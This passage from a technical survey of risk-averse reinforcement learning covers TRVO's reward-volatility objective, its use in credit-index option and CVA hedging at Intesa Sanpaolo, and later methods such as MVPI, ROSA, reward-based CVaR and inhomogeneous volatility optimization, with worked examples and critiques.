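Vittori and Trapletti continued this work at Intesa Sanpaolo without Restelli. In *Reinforcement Learning for Credit Index Option Hedging*, Mandelli, Pinciroli and colleagues (2023) applied TRVO to options on an index of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a borrower's default. The index covers 30 European banks and insurers. It is expensive to trade, so reducing trading costs can save more than it would with shares. In simulations with a typical gap between buying and selling prices, delta hedging a two-month option on €100 million, initially worth €530,000, incurred average trading costs of €136,000.

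The agents trained on 40,000 simulated episodes of 40 days each. In simulated tests, every agent earned more than the delta hedge, and some also had a lower standard deviation of total profit. The agents also did well when the simulated market's volatility varied at random, which it had not done in training.

They then used real index prices from mid-2020 to mid-2021, enough for five episodes. The option's value still came from a formula with a constant volatility of 60%, so only the hedging side of the test used fully real data. The delta hedge lost an average of €301,000 per episode. The agent with λ = 4 (in the paper's rescaled units) lost €158,000, and a much more cautious one with λ = 25 lost €246,000. Every agent beat the delta hedge in every episode.

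Five episodes are too few to estimate the spread of total profits, so Mandelli and colleagues measured how much profit varied along each episode, which is close to what TRVO penalises. No agent did better than the delta hedge on this measure. They call the increase in volatility very small compared with the savings. That is fair for λ = 25, where volatility was at most €100 higher, on a base of about €2,000, but for λ = 4 it was more than twice the delta hedge's level in one episode. They still conclude that the learned strategy beats the delta hedge on risk as well as reward, but their own results with real prices contradict this.

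### Episodes that end in default

A bank that trades derivatives with a client may lose money if the client defaults. The credit valuation adjustment (CVA) is the fair value of these possible losses, and the bank books changes in it as profit or loss. Traders hedge CVA with credit default swaps on the client and with instruments tied to the underlying market. A delta hedge works badly because the swaps are expensive, the pricing models are imperfect, and the loss jumps to its full size when the client defaults.

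Daluiso, Pinciroli and colleagues (2023), in *CVA Hedging by Risk-Averse Stochastic-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, adapted TRVO to CVA hedging and tested it on a single currency forward, an agreement to exchange two currencies later at a fixed rate. In their earlier tests, the agent had matched the theoretical hedge without costs or jumps. With costs, it saved money without a significant rise in volatility, partly by using cheap instruments to offset risks that were expensive to hedge directly. For a client close to default, it found a strategy that was quite different from the delta hedge and clearly outperformed it.

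Defaults are rare, so an agent could train for a long time and see very few. Restelli and his coauthors therefore simulate defaults more often than they really occur and give them correspondingly less weight, a method called importance sampling.

Default also ends the episode at a random time, so the original definition of the average reward no longer works. Multiplying the expected return by (1 − γ) gives an average only if the episode never ends, because only then do the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent earns 1 at each of ten steps before the episode ends. The old formula gives J = 0.096 instead of 1, so a constant reward would appear volatile.

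Daluiso and colleagues therefore had to redefine the average reward for runs of random length. TRVO's gradient needs a centre from which the discounted deviations cancel out on average, and the value with that property is

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗRₜ ] / E[ Σₜ γᵗ ],

with both sums stopping at the end of the run. Averaging each run's own mean would not work, because a run that ended in default after a day would then count as much as one that lasted a year.

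None of the papers on these experiments documents live trading or hedging with TRVO. The CVA paper recommends the approach for production use but does not report any such use. Mandelli and colleagues say their agent can advise a trader, or trade by itself if connected to the market, but they report tests only on simulated and historical prices.

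## Later algorithms and revised risk measures, 2021–2026

Standard value-based methods cannot handle TRVO's reward, R − λ(R − J)², because it changes with the policy. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle with an identity that Tengyang Xie and colleagues had applied to the return variance in 2018:

(E[R])² = max over y of { 2yE[R] − y² }

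The expression in braces equals (E[R])² − (y − E[R])², so it peaks at y = E[R]. Substituting the identity into η = E[R] − λE[R²] + λ(E[R])² gives

η = max over y of { E[R − λR² + 2λRy] − λy² }.

For a fixed y, the reward r − λr² + 2λry depends only on the state and the action, so maximising its average is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) alternates between two steps:

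1. Set y to the current policy's average reward J.
2. Hold y fixed and find the best policy for the reward r − λr² + 2λry.

Neither step can lower η, because the new policy is at least as good as the old one at the old y, and moving y to the new average can only raise the value further. At y = J, the reward differs from TRVO's only by the constant λJ², and moving y adds the bonus λ(J̃ − J)² that TRVO drops. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe TRVO as MVPI with TRPO as the solver for step 2. In practice, their derivation allows any other solver to be used instead. Methods that learn from old data also work, because the agent can recompute its stored rewards with the latest y.

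### Getting stuck

The alternation can stop at a poor policy. Suppose an agent chooses each day between a certain reward of 0 and a certain reward of 3, and λ = 1. Always choosing 3 is best, with η = 3. But an agent that starts out always choosing 0 has y = 0, so the modified reward for choosing 3 is 3 − 9 = −6, and the agent keeps choosing 0. TRVO has the same problem, because a mixture of 0s and 3s is volatile. As the agent chooses 3 more often, η falls until 3 makes up a third of its choices, and returns to zero only when 3 makes up two thirds.

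Luo and colleagues criticize both methods for this. The squared term can turn a good reward into a bad one, so the agent avoids rewarding states even when they add no risk. The effect can be worse early in training, because an unskilled agent may have a negative average reward, which makes the term 2λry lower the modified reward further. Raising λ gradually from zero would avoid this problem in the example above, because the agent would first learn to choose 3. With y = 3, the modified reward for that choice is 12, even at λ = 1.

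### A reward that never changes

In *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (2026), Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues at Intesa Sanpaolo, Vittori among them, point out that y is not strictly necessary when every run has the same length. Reward volatility is E[R²] − J², so among policies with the same J, the least volatile is the one with the smallest average squared reward. An ordinary algorithm should therefore be able to trace the whole Pareto frontier by maximising the plain reward

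r − β′r²

for different values of β′.

The β′ that corresponds to a given λ is not known in advance because it depends on J, the average reward of the policy the user is looking for. MVPI's reward can be written as (1 + 2λJ)r − λr², and dividing by 1 + 2λJ gives β′ = λ/(1 + 2λJ). Users can trace the whole frontier by trying many values of β′, but they have to search for the one that matches a particular λ.

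The division also fails if J is so negative that 1 + 2λJ ≤ 0. Suppose an agent can accept a sure loss of 3 or toss a coin and lose either 1 or 3. With λ = 2, η is −3 for the sure loss and −4 for the coin, so η favours the sure loss. But the plain reward averages −3 − 9β′ for the sure loss and −2 − 5β′ for the coin, so the coin scores higher for every β′ ≥ 0. Adding 3 to every reward solves this without changing the volatility or the ranking of policies by η.

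The remark makes TRVO's advantage over TRPO-exp on the S&P 500 harder to interpret. For small rewards, TRPO-exp's exponential reward is nearly the same as r − β′r², so in theory the two methods should have reached similar frontiers.

### Robot simulations

Zhang and colleagues tested MVPI on eight simulated robot tasks, with random noise added to every action. For step 2 they used TD3, a robot-control algorithm that learns from stored experience. Their program sets y to the average of recent rewards and makes one small policy update at a time instead of solving each problem fully, so the guarantee of steady improvement no longer strictly applies.

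Each agent trained for a million steps and then ran for 100 episodes. Its score was its average return minus the variance of its return. MVPI with TD3 scored higher than TRVO on seven of the eight tasks and ordinary TD3 on six. The table gives the changes relative to ordinary TD3 on the five tasks that involve walking, running, hopping or swimming.

| Task | MVPI with TD3: average return / variance | TRVO: average return / variance |
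|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −3% / −71% | −25% / −57% |
| Swimmer | −2% / −53% | −7% / +18% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% / −98% | −87% / −92% |
| Walker2d | −55% / −88% | −61% / 0% |
| Ant | −53% / −96% | −85% / −97% |

MVPI removed most of the variance on Hopper with almost no loss of average return. TRVO lost 85% of the average return on Ant but still scored 97% better than TD3, which shows how heavily this score weights variance.

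The comparison mainly tests the optimisers, since both methods pursue the same objective. Zhang and colleagues attribute MVPI's lead to the strength of TD3, and the "TRVO" in the test was a new implementation that replaced TRPO with PPO, a simpler relative. The results for three older methods that penalise return variance directly are more informative about the risk measure. Despite extensive tuning, these methods learned almost nothing, apart from one method on one task. Their inventors designed them for much smaller problems, but their poor performance still supports the view that per-step variance is easier to optimise with neural networks.

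### How much data risk aversion costs

Zhang and colleagues prove that MVPI converges but do not give a rate. Eldowa, Bisi and Restelli (2022) derive one for a simpler algorithm in *Finite Sample Analysis of Mean-Volatility Actor-Critic for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates its value function. Here that function is V^λ(s), the expected discounted sum of R − λ(R − J)² starting from state s. J is unknown, so the algorithm first estimates it from separate runs.

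The paper offers two ways to train the critic. The direct method inserts the estimate of J into the reward and learns V^λ from the result. The factored method learns the ordinary value function V and a function M, the expected discounted sum of squared rewards, and combines them afterwards:

V^λ(s) = (1 + 2λJ)V(s) − λM(s) − λJ²/(1−γ)

In the factored method, an error in J cannot affect how V and M are learned. For a given policy, the same V and M can also be used for every λ.

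With either method, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻² log(1/ε) samples to bring the expected squared slope of η down to ε, apart from an error due to the critic's limited accuracy. The risk-neutral version needs the same order of samples. In both cases, making ε ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as much data. A larger λ makes the bound worse because the error from estimating J grows with λ². A slope near zero doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the slope can also vanish near the policy of always choosing 0 in the earlier example.

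The analysis doesn't cover TRVO, which converged much faster in the paper's test. An agent moved a point along a line towards a target, and larger steps got it there sooner but with more noise. TRVO converged within 375,000 samples. After 3 million, the actor-critic method's frontier still differed from TRVO's, and Eldowa and colleagues suspect that the actor-critic method had plateaued.

For the variance of the return, researchers had proved only eventual convergence until Sangadi, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2025) analysed a variant of Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's method in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*. For a fixed policy, their critic's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, about as fast as that of Eldowa and colleagues' critic. They also show that a modified critic can use a step size chosen without knowledge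 of the problem's internal structure, whereas the mean-volatility analysis requires that knowledge.

The two objectives still differ in policy improvement. The algorithm still estimates the gradient of the return variance by random perturbation, and Sangadi and colleagues give a total sample complexity of order ε⁻⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε = 0.01 would require 100 million samples, compared with 10,000 for the mean-volatility method. This comparison is rough because the 2025 analysis assumes independent samples and a critic that can represent the values exactly. Both figures are upper bounds, so a better proof or algorithm could narrow the gap further.

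### Remembering past gains and losses

A risk-averse agent judged on its total return may need to keep track of how much it has already won or lost. For example, a trader might want only to avoid finishing with a loss. On the last day, a bet that wins or loses €5,000 is safe if the trader is €10,000 ahead but risky if the trader has only broken even, although the market is the same in both cases.

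Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization*, a paper that Restelli co-wrote, add two numbers to the state: the discounted sum of rewards so far and the current discount weight γᵗ. The agent then receives nothing until the run ends, when it gets a single reward that depends on the total return G. In terms of rewards (the paper uses costs), this final payment is:

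- for CVaR, ρ − max(ρ − G, 0)/α, where the best ρ is the value at risk;
- for a utility function u, simply u(G);
- for the mean-variance objective, G − λG² + 2λGy − λy², where the best y is the expected return.

For fixed ρ or y, each of these is an ordinary problem in the enlarged state. The algorithm, ROSA, collects runs with the current policy, updates ρ or y, rewrites the runs with the extra state variables and the final reward, and passes them to any standard learning method. It can handle preferences that no per-day utility can express, such as those of the cautious person in Osogami's example. Bisi and colleagues report benefits over specialised methods on simulated robots and real trading data.

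The drawback is that the agent gets no feedback until the end of a run, so it is hard to tell which actions helped. Cacciamani and colleagues consider such problems very unsuitable for genuine reinforcement learning unless there is a clever algorithm for the particular risk measure. They cite a 2025 comparison of hedging algorithms by Neagu, Godin and Kosseim, in which only direct policy search gave satisfactory results. Reward volatility avoids this difficulty because every step has its own reward, and the agent doesn't need to remember earlier rewards.

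### Gains that count as risk

In the coin example above, a sure loss of 3 scored better under the mean-volatility objective than a coin toss that would lose either 1 or 3, because variance penalizes rewards above the mean as well as below it. In 2023 Paolo Bonetti, Bisi and Restelli responded to this objection by replacing the variance with coherent risk measures of the per-step reward.

One of them is a reward-based CVaR, which averages the worst fraction α of single-step rewards, with states weighted by the state-occupancy measure. The sure loss always has a CVaR of −3. The coin has the same CVaR if α is at most 50% and a higher one otherwise, so it never ranks below the sure loss. The measure also distinguishes the bet that resembles selling crash insurance from the one that resembles buying it, which reward volatility does not.

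As with reward volatility, the per-step measure limits the corresponding measure of the return. The normalised return (1−γ)G is a weighted average of the rewards in a run. The shortfall of an average below any level ρ is at most the average of the individual shortfalls, so the CVaR formula gives

CVaR of (1−γ)G ≥ CVaR of R.

Improving the worst steps therefore raises a lower bound on the return in the worst runs, though the bound may be far below that return. Suppose a new coin toss each day sets the reward to +1 or −1. The reward-based CVaR at 10% is −1, but with γ = 0.99 the CVaR of the normalised return is only about −0.12. If a single toss sets the reward for every day, both CVaRs are −1. The reward-based CVaR is the same in both cases, as is reward volatility.

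### Differences that everyone can predict

Luo and colleagues also argue that per-step variance is a poor substitute for the variance of the return. If nothing is random, adding a constant to the reward at one step changes the per-step variance and possibly the choice of policy, while the variance of the return stays at zero.

This sensitivity to timing was the reason for introducing reward volatility, so the objection has little force for a bank that really wants steady daily profits. It is stronger when an uneven pattern is a natural part of the task. Cacciamani and colleagues, some of whom had used TRVO for hedging, show this with a two-step problem. The agent picks a number a₀. Its first reward s₁ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean a₀ and standard deviation |a₀|, and its second reward is 1 − s₁. The return is therefore always 1 and the average reward ½. Added up over both steps,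 the volatility is

2E[ (s₁ − ½)² ] = 2a₀² + 2(a₀ − ½)².

The first term comes from chance, and the second from the difference between the expected rewards. Their sum, the volatility, is smallest at a₀ = ¼, where the expected rewards are ¼ and ¾ and both rewards are uncertain. At a₀ = 0, the rewards are certain to be 0 and 1, but the volatility is ½ instead of ¼. The agent therefore accepts uncertainty to make its expected rewards more equal.

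The same thing happens in a standard finance problem. A trader has five days to sell a million shares at about $50 each. Selling quickly depresses the price, but selling slowly exposes the trader to market price changes. With the paper's parameters, selling everything at once costs about $2.56 million, and five equal daily sales cost about $0.66 million on average. But the profit or loss from holding a million shares for a day has a standard deviation of $950,000, so an extremely cautious trader should sell everything immediately.

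TRVO never sold everything immediately, however high its risk aversion was set. If sales take place at the start of each day, an immediate sale produces a guaranteed loss of $2.56 million on the first day and nothing on the other four. The squared deviations from the five-day average add up to about 5.3 trillion squared dollars, compared with about 1.1 trillion for five equal sales, where nearly all of the total comes from market risk. The immediate sale is therefore rated almost five times riskier under reward volatility, although it is the only plan without risk.

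### A separate target for each step

Cacciamani and colleagues' remedy is to measure each reward against the average for its own step:

ς² = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − R̄ₜ)² ], where R̄ₜ is the expected reward at step t, given that the run has not ended.

In the two-step problem, this inhomogeneous reward volatility is 2a₀², so the best choice is a₀ = 0. It is never larger than the original volatility summed in the same way, and with a fixed horizon it gives a tighter bound on the return variance. Unlike the original, it can't be reduced to the plain reward r − β′r², because the squared averages of the individual steps depend on more than the expected return.

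The corresponding algorithm, Inhomogeneous Volatility Optimization (IVO), works like TRVO but estimates a target for every step. In the share-selling problem, it produced the expected range of plans, from equal daily sales for a risk-neutral trader to an immediate sale for an extremely cautious one.

The new measure also can't distinguish the erratic trader from the steady one, the case that motivated the old measure, if the erratic trader's large gains and losses alternate predictably. Each day's result then equals its own target, so ς² is zero for both traders. Cacciamani and colleagues accept this because they don't consider a path of rewards known in advance risky in any financially meaningful sense. A bank with a daily loss limit would still want to distinguish the two traders.

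Problems also arise when the length of a run is uncertain. In a grid world, an agent loses 1 point per move, gains 35 at the goal and loses 35 in a trap. Each run lasts at most 35 moves, and on 8% of moves the agent goes in a random direction. A nearly risk-neutral agent takes the shortest path, which has four moves. An extremely risk-averse one heads straight into a trap. Cacciamani and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that an agent that wandered safely for 35 moves would also lose 35 points.

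Moderately risk-averse agents take the same narrow passage between the traps as the risk-neutral agent, but then waste two moves next to the goal and enter it on the sixth move. Random moves delay many runs past the fourth move, so the target for that move stays low and arriving then counts as a large deviation. By the sixth move nearly every run can reach the goal, so a high target causes few large deviations.

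Penalising gains less severely didn't fully solve the problem. One variant switches from a quadratic to a linear penalty once gains pass a threshold, after which each extra point of reward adds one point of penalty. Another uses an exponential utility, under which more reward is always better. Both produced some longer and safer routes, but some agents still made unnecessary moves before entering the goal.

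Cacciamani and colleagues suggest letting the agent save part of a reward and count it at a later step, but they could not test whether this works. The extra choice makes the problem infeasible to solve exactly, and IVO, which relies on neural networks, has trouble finding the unusual detours even without that choice.
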